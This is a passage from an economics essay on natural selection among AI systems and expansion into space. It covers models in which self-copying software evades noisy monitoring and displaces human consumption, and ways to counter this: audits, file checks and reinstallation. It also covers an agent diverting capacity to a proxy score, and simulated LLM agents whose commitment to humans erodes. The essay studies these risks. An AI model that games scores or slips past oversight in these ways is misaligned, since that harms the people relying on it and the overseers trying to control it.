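This function does not meet all the paper's technical conditions. For example, Ely and Szentes require the first bit of hardware to be almost infinitely productive, but here it adds output at a rate of only 4. With one unit of electricity, consumption is 4H/(H + 1) − H, which is highest at H = 1. Output is then 2. One unit replaces the hardware and people consume the other.

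A competitive market can reach this result. Each firm runs one unit of hardware, buys e units of electricity and produces 4e/(1 + e). If hardware and electricity each cost 1 per unit, the firm buys one unit of electricity, produces 2 and makes no profit. The owners of the electricity receive the whole value of consumption as rent on a fixed factor, like the landowner in the section on wages.

Ely and Szentes then assume that software determines how a machine's output is divided. A machine running an AI of type h uses its first h units of output to make new machines and the rest as consumption goods. Every new machine carries an exact copy of the software that made it. Firms decide how much electricity a machine gets, and can unplug it, but they can't change its software. Efficiency requires type 1, which replaces itself once and then produces consumption goods.

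In a *market equilibrium*, firms maximise profit at the going prices, supply equals demand, and no firm could profit by entering. Each machine leaves exactly one successor, since otherwise the stock would grow or shrink. The equilibrium is *evolutionarily stable* if a batch of machines with altered software, perhaps from a copying error, never outgrows the ordinary ones when it starts out too small to affect prices.

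### Software that buyers understand

If buyers can tell each machine's exact type, every type can have its own price. Suppose machines of type 1 or lower sell for 1 and machines that make more copies sell for nothing.

A firm with a type 1.1 machine could buy one unit of electricity at a price of 1. The machine would make 1.1 worthless machines and 0.9 units of consumption goods, so the firm would lose 0.1. The firm would also lose money if it bought any other amount of electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged. This type of machine leaves no copies, and the efficient economy is stable.

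This protection depends on prices. The efficient economy is also an equilibrium when every type sells for 1. At those prices, 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods are worth as much as one of each, so the firm has no reason to withhold electricity and the variant spreads. Transparent software therefore makes a stable, efficient economy possible but does not guarantee it.

### Software that buyers cannot tell apart

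If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at one price and receive the same electricity. The type 1.1 machine then makes 1.1 copies of itself each generation while an ordinary machine makes one. After 50 generations its line has grown by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117.

Consumption eventually falls to zero instead of settling at a slightly lower level. The stock of machines holds steady only if each machine leaves one successor. A type 1.1 machine does so only when a shortage of electricity cuts its output to 1, all of which goes into the successor. For example, suppose that type 1.1 has replaced the ordinary machines, starting with a stock of 1, and that all machines share the electricity equally. The stock grows by 10% a generation, and by the eleventh generation there are so many machines that none has any output left for people.

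The stock of machines then approaches 3. Each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces 1 unit of output. Total output is 3, which is higher than in the efficient economy, but all of it goes into replacing machines, so consumption is zero.

This is not yet a market equilibrium. Machines that only replace themselves earn no money to pay for electricity, so electricity would have to be free. But a firm could then give its type 1.1 machine more electricity, let it finish its 1.1 copies and sell the rest of its output to people. An equilibrium without consumption needs software that never starts making goods for people. In the example, type 4 meets this condition because no machine can produce more than 4, however much electricity it gets. The stock of type 4 machines is also 3.

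Ely and Szentes prove that this equilibrium is stable and that the efficient one is not. A machine that reserved a tenth of its output for people would leave only 0.9 successors, and after 50 generations its line would shrink to about 0.5% of its original size. The electricity supply limits every type that tries to make at least one copy to exactly one successor, so none of them can outgrow type 4.

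Hadfield and Koh describe the result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets use resources efficiently. It also shows a limit to the protection that rent offered in earlier sections. People still own all the electricity, but its price is zero because no firm can turn it into anything people want. Rent gives owners a surplus only if they can get output in a useful form, and in this model that depends on the software.

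Unplugging machines doesn't restore consumption either. Owners can shut the type 4 machines down, but they need the old software to start again.

### Noisy signals

In the third case, buyers observe a signal about the firm that produced the machine:

S = number of machines the firm made + X

where X is a random error between −a and a. The price can depend on this signal. In the efficient economy, each firm makes one machine, so all signals lie between 1 − a and 1 + a, and buyers treat every machine in that range as ordinary.

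Suppose buyers punish variants as harshly as possible by scrapping every machine whose signal falls outside the range. A variant with h slightly above 1 then multiplies each generation by

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. This factor equals 1 for ordinary machines. To see whether a slightly higher h increases it, Ely and Szentes calculate its slope, which is their Equation 9:

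G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the probability density of the error. The first term is the benefit of making more copies, weighted by the chance that they pass. The second is the loss from pushing more signals out of range, since all h copies are lost whenever that happens.

For a variant very close to type 1, only an error close to the maximum a pushes the signal out of range. If such errors become vanishingly rare, the second term tends to zero while the first tends to 1. Variants close enough to type 1 therefore gain more from extra copies than they lose through detection, so the efficient economy is unstable. This holds for any nonzero a. Only the equilibrium without human consumption is stable.

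The table shows two kinds of error, both with a maximum of 0.05: one where larger errors are steadily less likely, and one where all errors up to the maximum are equally likely.

| Copies made (h) | Chance of passing, large errors rarer | Growth factor | Chance of passing, all errors equally likely | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 99.98% | 1.0008 | 99% | 0.991 |
| 1.0025 | 99.88% | 1.0012 | 97.5% | 0.977 |
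| 1.01 | 98% | 0.990 | 90% | 0.909 |
| 1.05 | 50% | 0.525 | 50% | 0.525 |
| 1.1 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When large errors are rarer, buyers catch the type 1.1 machine every time, but variants very close to type 1 spread. The fastest of them, type 1.0025, takes about 3,800 generations, instead of 50, to grow 117-fold. Its growth per generation is about a²/2, so errors a tenth as large would slow it by a factor of 100. In this case, more precise signals can delay the efficient economy's collapse for a very long time but cannot prevent it.

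When all errors are equally likely, every variant shrinks. The theorem's proof treats the second term of Equation 9 as zero because g is continuous, but the term is zero only if g also falls to zero at the maximum error. With equally likely errors, g is 1/(2a), or 10 in the example, and Equation 9 gives 1 − 10 = −9 at h = 1. The efficient economy can then be stable whenever a is below one half. The theorem is worded too generally, but it covers the more natural case, because errors with many small, independent causes usually become rare near their maximum.

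The model also assumes that buyers never suspect a variant when an ordinary machine could have produced the same signal. If errors follow a bell curve, they have no maximum size, so an ordinary machine could produce any signal and buyers ignore signals altogether. More suspicious buyers would do better. For example, if the typical error is 0.01 and buyers think one machine in a million is of type 1.1, a signal of 1.1 would make them almost certain they had found one, though they would still miss a machine of type 1.001.

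The theorem identifies which equilibria withstand a small invasion. It does not model the economy after an invasion succeeds, so it does not show when the collapse would happen or how people would respond as consumption fell.

### Copying errors, reinstallation and audits

Because small variants have such a small advantage, the result depends heavily on exact inheritance. The fastest variant in the table grows by about 0.12% a generation, so its line would shrink if 0.2% of its copies came out with ordinary software. Errors in the other direction would create new variants, but their lines would also shrink.

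Owners could produce the same effect deliberately, without detecting anything, by reinstalling approved software on a random 0.2% of new machines. Without signals, random reinstallation would have to reach more than 9% of machines to stop type 1.1, and more than half to stop a type that makes two copies. With signals to expose large deviations, reinstallation would only have to dilute small ones, so the two together could keep the efficient economy stable. Ely and Szentes exclude this remedy by assuming that people cannot modify the software.

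Buyers in the model also judge a machine by a single signal and keep no record of its ancestors. Exact copies share the same tendency, so an auditor could average the signals from a whole lineage. With the less frequent large errors in the table, averaging about 1,100 signals would separate type 1.0025 from type 1 by four standard errors. By the time such a variant became common in a large economy, an auditor would have far more signals than this, and owners could remove every machine descended from it.

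A simpler check is to compare each copy with the approved file, as Bostrom suggested for uploads. This works even if nobody understands the file. It is less useful if machines keep learning after installation, and it fails if the approved version already promotes itself or if a machine can report a false result.

These possibilities explain much of the disagreement with Boudry and Friederich. Breeders can keep pedigrees and stop an unwanted line from reproducing. The buyers in this model want useful machines just as much, but they have no pedigrees and can't change the software. Domestication can survive competition between firms if owners keep pedigrees and remain able to change the software.

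Monitoring is free in the market model, but in practice somebody has to pay for it. In a separate model by Lo and Zhao, people who evaluate AI systems bear a cost while everyone shares the benefit, so selection favours people who leave the work to others. Even if evaluators receive some private benefit, evaluation survives only when enough people already take part.

Lo and Zhao reach a more hopeful conclusion about imperfect information. In their model, copies that share software or infrastructure can fail together, and people can restore the ones that have helped them. If people identify helpful copies accurately enough, even if not perfectly, selection favours some help to humans, although helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times.

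When a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model helps people slightly less often, it loses their support roughly in proportion, whereas a machine in the market model that makes slightly too many copies is barely more likely to be detected. However, the incentive to help people disappears once AI systems can restore themselves well enough, and the amount of help that selection favours may be too small for humans to survive.

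### Rising costs, contracts and profit

In the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen replied to a 2023 draft. He welcomed having a model at last and suggested three changes, including dropping the assumption of constant returns, because rising costs would make it harder for powerful machines to keep reproducing.

The model already has one kind of rising cost, since electricity is limited and each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Making machines harder to build as their number grows would reduce the final number, but would not necessarily leave any output for consumption. If building each machine takes as many units of output as there are machines in the economy, the stock in the example settles at about 1.56 instead of 3, but replacing it still takes all the output.

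Costs that rise steeply within each firm could do more to stop these variants. An ordinary machine in the efficient economy has one unit of output left after replacing itself. To stop type 1.1, its extra tenth of a machine would have to cost more than that unit, or over ten times the normal price per machine. Stopping type 1.01 would require a price over a hundred times normal for its extra hundredth of a machine. Only a strict limit on how many machines each machine can build would stop every variant.

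Cowen also proposed better contracts between people and machines, because destroying detected variants seemed to be the only human strategy in the draft. A contract can influence a machine that cares about its reward, but the machines in this model don't; they follow a fixed rule for dividing output. Adding contracts would therefore require a different kind of agent.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an agent that values its firm's profit but also a score that its owner doesn't care about, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the intended problem. The agent divides computing capacity between useful work and raising this score. It diverts capacity from useful work until it values the profit lost from diverting one more unit as much as the gain in its score.

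Market prices discourage diversion in this economy. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer human workers, because human labor complements useful AI work. Wages then fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and gives agents more reason to do it. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. This risk lowers the expected profit from useful work without affecting the score, so it encourages more diversion. The economy can therefore have both a low-diversion and a high-diversion equilibrium.

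Pinter prompted four language models for plausible parameter values. Their twelve central assessments imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a single equilibrium in each case. The low diversion comes mostly from the parameter values, which are the models' guesses.

Pinter, who cites a December 2025 version of Ely and Szentes's paper, keeps the agents' goals fixed under selection. Diverted capacity raises a score but builds no copies, so the agents that divert most do not become more common. If diverted capacity did build copies, selection would favour agents that cared less about profit, and prices would discipline the agents less.

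Cowen also suggested considering variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. For example, software that overwrote its rivals but divided output in the usual way could take over every machine without reducing consumption. In Ely and Szentes's model, all hardware is equally useful to every type and software spreads only onto newly built machines, so extra copies must use output that people would otherwise consume.

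### Agents that police one another

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes human control altogether and asks whether AI agents could make each other treat people generously. In the model, one group of agents grows barley and another grows hops. The two groups must trade to make beer, and each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in new farms. New farms inherit their parents' principles. Agents can see each other's principles before trading, which removes the central difficulty in Ely and Szentes's model.

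Agents that simply share with humans lose to selfish agents, which expand faster. Refusing to trade with selfish agents helps, but this defence can fail because an agent loses nothing by dropping its refusal rule while everyone shares. Once enough agents have dropped it, selfish newcomers find trading partners. Chassang proves that a recursive rule, under which agents also refuse to trade with anyone who lacks it, can resist any small invasion.

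Chassang simulated 100 farms over 100 rounds, using a language model to make their decisions and revise their principles, and ran the simulation ten times for each set of starting principles.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse partners who do not | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
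| Share, and apply the recursive rule | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |

The recursive rule preserved the largest share for humans but hardly increased the amount they received, because agents rejected so many trades. Under all three sets of principles, humans' share fell to about 6% in the last 20 rounds. As the farms revised their principles, advice about seeds and growth gradually displaced the commitment to humans, though the farms rarely became openly selfish.

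Chassang explains why the recursive rule fails by considering repeated mutations in a finite population. Suppose enforcers give half their beer to humans and trade only with each other. If a fraction u of farms is selfish, a selfish farm can invest an amount proportional to u, while an enforcer can invest half of 1 − u. Enforcers therefore grow faster only while fewer than a third of farms are selfish. A run of mutations can push the population past that point, and moving it back takes many more mutations. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of enforcers is about 0.1% in a population of 11 and tends to zero as the population grows.

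Agents do better if they apply their principles only while they form a large enough majority. Chassang's *pragmatic* enforcers share with humans and exclude others under that condition. When they are fewer, they keep their beer, leaving humans nothing from them, and trade freely, so they no longer grow more slowly than selfish agents. With suitable thresholds, they prevail in the long run in the mathematical model. In the simulation, they kept a larger share for humans, for longer, than the other types did.

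## Expansion into unclaimed space and whether spending on a goal can wait

Most of the resources that Earth's descendants could reach have no owner, unlike those that agents compete for in markets and machine populations. The Sun alone contains 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and there are other stars and galaxies beyond it. Travel between stars or galaxies takes years to billions of years, so nobody can easily call back or punish an agent that has left. If the first to reach a star can also keep it, one race could settle resource shares for as long as the stars last. An agent that wants music or happy lives can spend resources on them during the race or wait until afterwards.

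### Selection at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks what kind of colonists would lead a race for unclaimed space after many generations. He pictures stars as oases in a desert. A *seed*, or self-copying probe, lands at an oasis, builds up capital and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first gets the oasis, because he doubts anyone could enforce a prior claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists differ in what they want and that no authority controls them.

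Faster or tougher seeds cost more, so a colony that improves its seeds can launch fewer of them. The expected number that reach a new oasis is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, C is the cost of one seed and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. Hanson shows that G equals 1 at the leading edge. If it were 2, a colony could launch earlier or send its seeds further and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead of the others and form a new leading edge. This continues until all the growth at each oasis goes into replacing the seeds lost in flight.

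A colony can sometimes do better by sending far fewer seeds and making each one tougher. Suppose the risk per light-year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey. A seed that faces half the risk per light-year then has a one-in-a-million chance. A million of these tougher seeds would produce as many survivors on average as a trillion plain ones, so it would be worth spending up to a million times the resources on each.

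Spending on other goals slows expansion. Suppose capital grows at 10% a year, seeds fly at 80% of light speed, 5% of them fail per light-year and the next oasis is 100 light-years away. With continuous compounding, a colony must launch about 148 seeds for one to arrive on average. If it starts with one seed's worth of capital, it needs 50 years to build them, and the flight takes 125 years, so the frontier moves at 57% of light speed. If the colony spends part of its capital on something else, it needs more than 50 years to build the same number.

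| Capital spent before launch | Extra wait per generation | Loss of frontier speed | Delay after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 years | 0.06% | 100 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 0.6% | 1,054 years |
| 50% | 6.9 years | 3.8% | 6,931 years |
| 90% | 23 years | 11.6% | 23,026 years |

A colonist that spends on its goal loses only a little speed, but the delay accumulates, and eventually faster colonists are already at every oasis it reaches. Hanson also found that colonists in a steadily moving wave become infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave, much like the most patient owners in a capital market.

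*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) describes frontier colonists who spend almost nothing on luxuries and don't care what state they leave an oasis in. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that this description would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### What the frontier leaves behind

In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists who fall behind find more oases already occupied. They stay longer at each stop, send out more seeds and accept poorer oases, but they keep chasing the frontier. They also ignore resources that support only slow growth. Hanson compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

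The resources that colonists leave behind could be most of the total. Hanson suggested that an alien wave might already have passed our region and left starlight and stellar mass untouched because exploiting them took too long. Neither of his papers estimates what fraction of all resources the colonization race consumes. The model explains why frontier colonists would have little to spare, but it doesn't show that little would remain for anyone else.

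In the later essay, Hanson also considers colonists who stop advancing. A lineage can leave a few of them behind and remain competitive for a long time. In the example above, leaving 1% of capital at each oasis slows the frontier by only 0.06%. If enough resources remain at an oasis for capital to keep growing at 10% a year, the 1% grows back to the original amount in 46 years.

Once established, these colonists could resist invaders and resettle empty oases nearby. They would then decide what happens in most of the colonised volume. Hanson calls their behaviour somewhat arbitrary because selection acts on it only weakly, so it could include art or happy lives.

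### Expanding first and spending later

A civilisation that plans ahead can exploit this weakness in selection by launching the same seeds as a power-maximiser, at the same speed, with an added instruction to start creating happy lives once the frontier has moved on. Its only disadvantage during the race is then having to carry that instruction.

A seed must already carry an AI system, star maps and factory designs. Suppose data storage makes up a thousandth of its mass, and the instruction takes up a billionth of that storage. Adding the instruction raises the seed's mass by a trillionth and, with the same launch energy, lowers its speed by less than a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, this delays the seed by less than four days. Differences in braking time or damage from dust could easily matter more.

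The civilisation would still burn resources for speed early on, when using one star as fuel might help it gain many others. As the reachable universe fills up, each star burned gains fewer new ones, so the civilisation starts spending its stars on its goal instead. A power-maximiser might keep burning stars after that point, but doing so would gain it the least territory then.

Expansion can also return far more energy than it uses. Accelerating a 500-tonne payload to 87% of light speed, together with the fuel it needs to stop, takes about 1.7 × 10^23 joules if the engines are perfect. A star like the Sun emits about 70 billion times as much energy every year. An investor who discounts at 3% a year and has to wait 500 years for that energy would still value one year's output at 27,000 times the energy used for the trip.

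The people who funded the seed would not receive all of this return. A colony could send home research results, designs and entertainment by radio, but shipping matter back is slow or wasteful. If the colonists refuse to share, those at home gain only a new trading partner. An agent that cares only about life at home may then have little reason to fund the trip, but one that cares how distant stars are used still has a strong reason to do so.

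### How much speed extra energy buys

The physicist's version of the question is how much of its resources a racer has to burn. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes a mature civilisation that can convert matter perfectly into energy. If it turns a fraction f of its launch budget into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, their speed is

v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The table applies this to a budget equal to the mass of 100 probes.

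| Budget burned | Probes launched | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Volume reached in a given time (light = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0.436 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.866 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99985 |

Raising the burned share from 50% to 90% increases speed by 15%. Raising it further to 99% adds only another 0.5% and leaves a single probe.

Launch mass and collisions with gas and dust also limit a probe's speed. A probe that has to stop under its own power needs a launch mass of at least 3.7 times its payload at 87% of light speed and about 20 times at 99.5%. Gas between the stars heats its front with about 46 kilowatts per square metre at 87% and 150 at 94%, and a large enough dust grain can destroy it. If such hazards set a top speed, a power-maximiser gains nothing by using more energy than it needs to reach that speed.

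Launching probes can also use only a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. By Sandberg's formula, the mass of one Sun could send 54,000 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of the roughly 10^22 reachable stars. Burning ten billion stars, his round figure for our galaxy, would use up a trillionth of those stars.

Sandberg concludes that a race in speed alone need not waste much, but a race in the number of probes could. Once rivals reach the top speed, each additional probe gives its sender another chance of arriving first, and rivals could spend any amount on more probes.

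### How many generations the race takes

A direct launch uses few resources, whereas colonists on Hanson's frontier burn the best resources at every stop to reach the next. Much of the disagreement comes from the assumed length of each jump. Hanson assumes that no seed can quickly and reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so crossing a billion light-years would take more than 1,000 generations, or ten million if each jump covered 100 light-years. Sandberg assumes that probes can travel directly between galaxies, which leaves few generations for selection to act on.

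Cosmic expansion slows probes relative to the galaxies around them, which gives them some reason to stop and accelerate again. Sandberg reports calculations by Stuart Armstrong in which a probe launched at half the speed of light, with no later acceleration, reaches about 4.0 billion light-years. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again extends this to 7.5 billion. Continuous acceleration would extend it only to 7.7 billion, so stopping more often would add little.

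The race for unclaimed space also has an end, because the universe is expanding too quickly for even light sent out now to reach galaxies more than about 15 billion light-years away. A disadvantage that would ruin a civilisation in an endless race may therefore have little time to take effect.

### A small speed difference in three dimensions

How much a civilisation loses by delaying depends on whether rivals want the same stars. If two civilisations expand into separate regions, the volume each reaches grows with the cube of its speed. Hanson notes that a civilisation expanding at 79% of another's speed reaches about half the volume. One that is 1% slower reaches 97% as much and holds 49.2% of the combined total.

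Now suppose the two civilisations start ten light-years apart, set off at the same time and try to settle every star in all directions. Whichever reaches a star first keeps it. The faster civilisation eventually surrounds the slower one, which keeps a sphere whose diameter is roughly the distance between their homes divided by the relative speed difference. The table gives the slower civilisation's share of a region with a radius of 15 billion light-years, ignoring cosmic expansion and chance delays.

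| Slower civilisation's speed disadvantage | Its share if they start 10 light-years apart | Its share if they start 2.5 million light-years apart |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| One part in ten billion | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| One part in a billion | 3.7% | 50.0% |
| One part in a million | Less than a billionth | 49.8% |
| One part in ten thousand | Less than a billionth | 27.5% |
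| One part in a hundred | Less than a billionth | 0.00006% |

An agent with the added instruction loses almost nothing in this contest, but an agent with a habit that slows its expansion by one part in a million loses nearly everything if its rival starts nearby. Diminishing returns to energy do not by themselves protect an agent that diverts energy from expansion. Doubling the total energy of a probe that already travels at 99.5% of light speed makes it only 0.4% faster, but the faster probe still arrives first.

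The spender can protect its share if it can match the rival's speed using a small part of the resources at stake, or if there is a physical speed limit that neither can exceed. Chance delays also help, because a seed that is slower by one part in a billion falls only ten years behind over ten billion light-years. Ordinary differences in launch or braking times could therefore decide who lands first.

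The same sensitivity favors whoever starts out richer. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups have the same technology and can see each other's plans. The group with more resources sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations at higher speed and takes everything. A poorer group can concentrate on fewer targets, launch secretly or invest first.

In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years if it launched at once, but it can arrive in 214 if it harvests nearby systems first and then travels faster. To beat its rival, it has to harvest for between seven and 40 years. The richer group could have prevented this by harvesting those systems itself, so expanding steadily before racing can beat racing immediately.

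The contest for unclaimed space may begin well before anyone leaves for another star. The forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that supplies the energy to build more collectors. A rival that starts four years late there would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up. A commenter replied that industry on Earth would grow in a similar way, so no country with the technology would wait a year while a rival expanded. If someone gains a large lead, Sandberg's model implies that the leader's goals could determine what happens to most of the stars.

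### The strategy-stealing assumption and its failures

The plan to race first and spend later is a case of the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied the idea to AI. Christiano assumed that for any strategy an AI with other goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can later use it for many purposes. He explained in the discussion that he meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, such as an argument that a particular way of aligning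 AI would lead to an acceptable outcome.

The researcher Wei Dai objected that people might not understand an AI's more complex strategies well enough to copy them. Christiano replied that people's own AI systems would judge which resources to gather, and that people would only need to want flexible influence and control over that influence. But he agreed that people might neglect the distant future, or hand their resources to an AI with different goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

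A civilisation that understands every strategy may still be unwilling to use some of them. A strategy could break a moral rule, such as the ban on lying mentioned in the first section, or it could itself do harm. For example, if the most efficient seeds suffer, a civilisation that wants happy lives has to accept the suffering or build slower seeds. A paperclip maximiser would use the efficient seeds because it doesn't care about suffering.

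Expansion also takes more energy if a civilisation brings vulnerable dependants. Launching a 500-tonne payload takes about 17 million times as much energy as launching a 30-gram one at the same speed. A civilisation that insists on taking biological humans along will therefore lose to one that sends small machines. The civilisation with humans can avoid much of this disadvantage by sending machines first and letting people follow, provided that the machines reserve the stars they reach for those people.

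Thinking carefully before expanding also delays the launch. Sandberg calculates that a civilisation that launches 1,000 years late must travel about one part in a million faster to catch up over a billion light-years. It loses nothing by waiting if better technology provides that extra speed, but if everyone has already reached the same top speed, a rival that launched earlier arrives first.

The power-maximiser is the hardest competitor to imitate. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy makes the next launch 1% faster. A power-maximiser that cares only about how fast it expands will always burn the galaxy. An agent that wants to fill galaxies with happy lives has to weigh the lost galaxy against the others it might gain, because if it always burned them too, it would destroy the galaxies it wanted to fill.

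### Waste that bargaining can prevent

A paperclip maximiser and a civilisation that wants happy lives both end up with less if they burn resources racing for unclaimed space than if they agree to split it. Suppose the two compete for a galaxy, each wins a share of it equal to its share of the total resources burned, and each wants to keep as much as it can, net of what it burned. In equilibrium, each burns a quarter of a galaxy's worth of resources to win half the galaxy, so together they waste half of what they win and each gains a net quarter. If they split the galaxy without racing, each keeps the full half. With ten equal rivals, racing wastes 90% of what they win.

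Now suppose one of the two is a power-maximiser that burns a whole galaxy's worth of resources no matter what it gets in return. The other's best response is to burn nothing and give up the galaxy. The power-maximiser has no reason to accept an offer to save resources, because it wants to burn them.

A power-maximiser that wants to control as many resources as possible also wants to avoid burning them, so it might agree to a split. Bargaining fails with an agent that values speed or consumption for its own sake and places no value on the resources a truce would save. The alternative is rules that stop such agents from arising or growing.

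Rules and agreements also need enforcement, which distance makes difficult. The Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares an interstellar government to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. By contrast, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to the philosopher Phil Torres that his Hobbesian picture of space, in which no common power keeps the peace, is largely flawed.

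Hanson thinks that while the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, a later and richer mission can overrun colonists who break the rules, but that once growth and innovation slow, a colonist near the frontier can escape for good. Sandberg likewise expects major waste if colonists lose contact before they have agreed on good rules. He adds that resources might achieve 10^30 times more in the far future than if they are used early, in which case much more than fuel would be at stake in a truce.

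### Attack and defence

The first to arrive keeps its resources only if it can stop others from taking them. Hanson expects defence to take few resources because an invader has to build a force and carry it across interstellar space, while the defender uses what is already there. Sandberg describes how even a weak owner can deter an invader by threatening to destroy its resources rather than surrender them, so that the invader would lose what it used in the attack. This threat deters an invader that wants the resources, but not a power-maximiser that wants them destroyed or the owner removed.

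*3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that defending a star with a completed Dyson swarm takes a fifth of the effort of attacking it, or perhaps only a twentieth. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the defences as they were a century ago and has to wait another century to learn whether its strike worked, while the defender can rebuild. New colonies lack this advantage, and the essay predicts close fights over them.

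If one unit of defence can offset five units of attack, an owner facing an equally rich attacker spends 20% of its resources on defence and has 80% left for its goal. If five equally rich neighbours attack together, it needs all its resources for defence. The spender from the first section, with 0.7% of all resources, faces a rival about 140 times as rich and could not survive if that rival attacked with everything it had.

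Even a secure owner may have to spend resources on defence forever. A laser beam travels as fast as the light that would reveal it, so the owner gets no warning without sensors and debris far from the star. The essay compares this defence to a standing army, which reduces every owner's surplus, even if nobody ever attacks.

These ratios are guesses about technology that nobody has built. A weapon that destroys whole regions could reverse them. A hypothetical example is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light. If just one civilisation in a million would trigger it, then about 1,000 out of a billion independent civilisations would do so. Since there is no defence against such a bubble, owners would have to prevent anyone from starting one.

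### Keeping a goal during the wait

Waiting also fails if the agent loses its goal before it starts to spend. Suppose each generation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the instruction to stop and create happy lives. After 20 generations, 98% of lineages still have it. After 1,000 generations, 37% do, and after 10,000, almost none do.

Digital copying can make accidental loss of the instruction much rarer. If a seed carries three copies and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage, the chance that two or more are damaged is about three in a trillion. The extra copies add little mass. However, like the file checks in the previous section, they do not stop a mind from changing as it learns.

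Selection does little to remove a goal during the wait, because a lineage that plans to stop expanding later behaves like one that never will. But selection also does nothing to preserve the goal, since a lineage that starts to value expansion for its own sake keeps up with the others and carries on expanding when the time comes to spend. Preventing such drift can itself be a small disadvantage in expanding, because an agent that cares less about passing on its exact goal might use fewer resources to check its copies.

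In Hanson's account, some colonists stay behind to develop the regions they settle. The share of settled regions that a civilisation devotes to happy lives depends on its share of the frontier and on the fraction of its colonies that still carry the instruction to leave someone behind. If it holds half the frontier but only 37% of its colonies carry the instruction, about 18% of the settled regions go to happy lives. If there are only a few generations of colonies and the instruction is copied reliably, the figure stays close to half.

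## Rules on property, copying and conflict that change the outcome

In most of the models so far, a landowner who spends only the rent keeps the land forever. Keeping it requires courts, police or armies, which the models leave out. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, an organiser's account of a 2025 meeting about society after AI can do all human work, describes the best available plan as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. Whether they hold depends on how much an attacker would have to spend or lose, and on which rules the powerful enforce.

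### What insecure property costs

In the standard economic model of conflict, each agent divides its resources between production and fighting. All output goes into a common pool, and each agent takes a share of the pool equal to its share of the total fighting effort.

Suppose two agents own 100 units between them and put f₁ and f₂ into fighting. The pool is X = 100 − f₁ − f₂, and the first agent receives

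f₁/(f₁ + f₂) × X

Another unit of fighting raises the first agent's share by f₂/(f₁ + f₂)², but it also takes one unit out of the pool. The agent stops adding force when the gain equals its share of the loss:

f₂ × X = f₁ × (f₁ + f₂)

The second agent's condition is the same with f₁ and f₂ exchanged. Both conditions hold only when each agent puts 25 into fighting. Half of all resources then go into the conflict, and each agent ends up with 25.

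This happens whether the agents started with 50 each or with 70 and 30. In the second case, the richer agent loses 45 and the poorer one loses 5. Economists call this the paradox of power. The two gain equally from another unit of force, so the poorer agent matches its rival's force as long as it has enough resources.

An agent that owns less than 25 units cannot match its rival's spending on fighting. The spender from the first section, with 0.7% of all resources, would put everything into fighting. It would still finish with 7.7 units, 11 times what it started with, because its rival would lose more than it gained by building a force more than 11 times as large.

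That result assumes that a side with one eleventh of its rival's force still wins a twelfth of the pool. Fighting may be more decisive, leaving the weaker side with a smaller share. We can model this by raising each side's force to a power m greater than 1 before calculating the shares.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share of resources that two equals put into fighting | Final holdings of an agent that starts with 0.7 out of 100 |
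|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.2 |

### When a small owner can hold on

Owners usually fortify their property, and rivals can inspect the defences before attacking. Suppose an owner holds property worth V and spends d on defence, and each unit of defence offsets D units of attack. A rival that spends a on attack captures the fraction a/(a + D × d) of the property. The first unit of attack therefore gains the rival V/(D × d). If D × d is at least V, the rival gains no more than it spends, so it stays away. The owner can therefore deter every attack by spending V/D.

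When D is less than 2, complete deterrence uses more resources than it saves, so the owner does better to spend V × D/4 and accept some losses.

The landowner in the section on wages received a rent of 28 per period, and a copy cost 0.1 to run. If the landowner hires copies as guards, the rent divides as follows.

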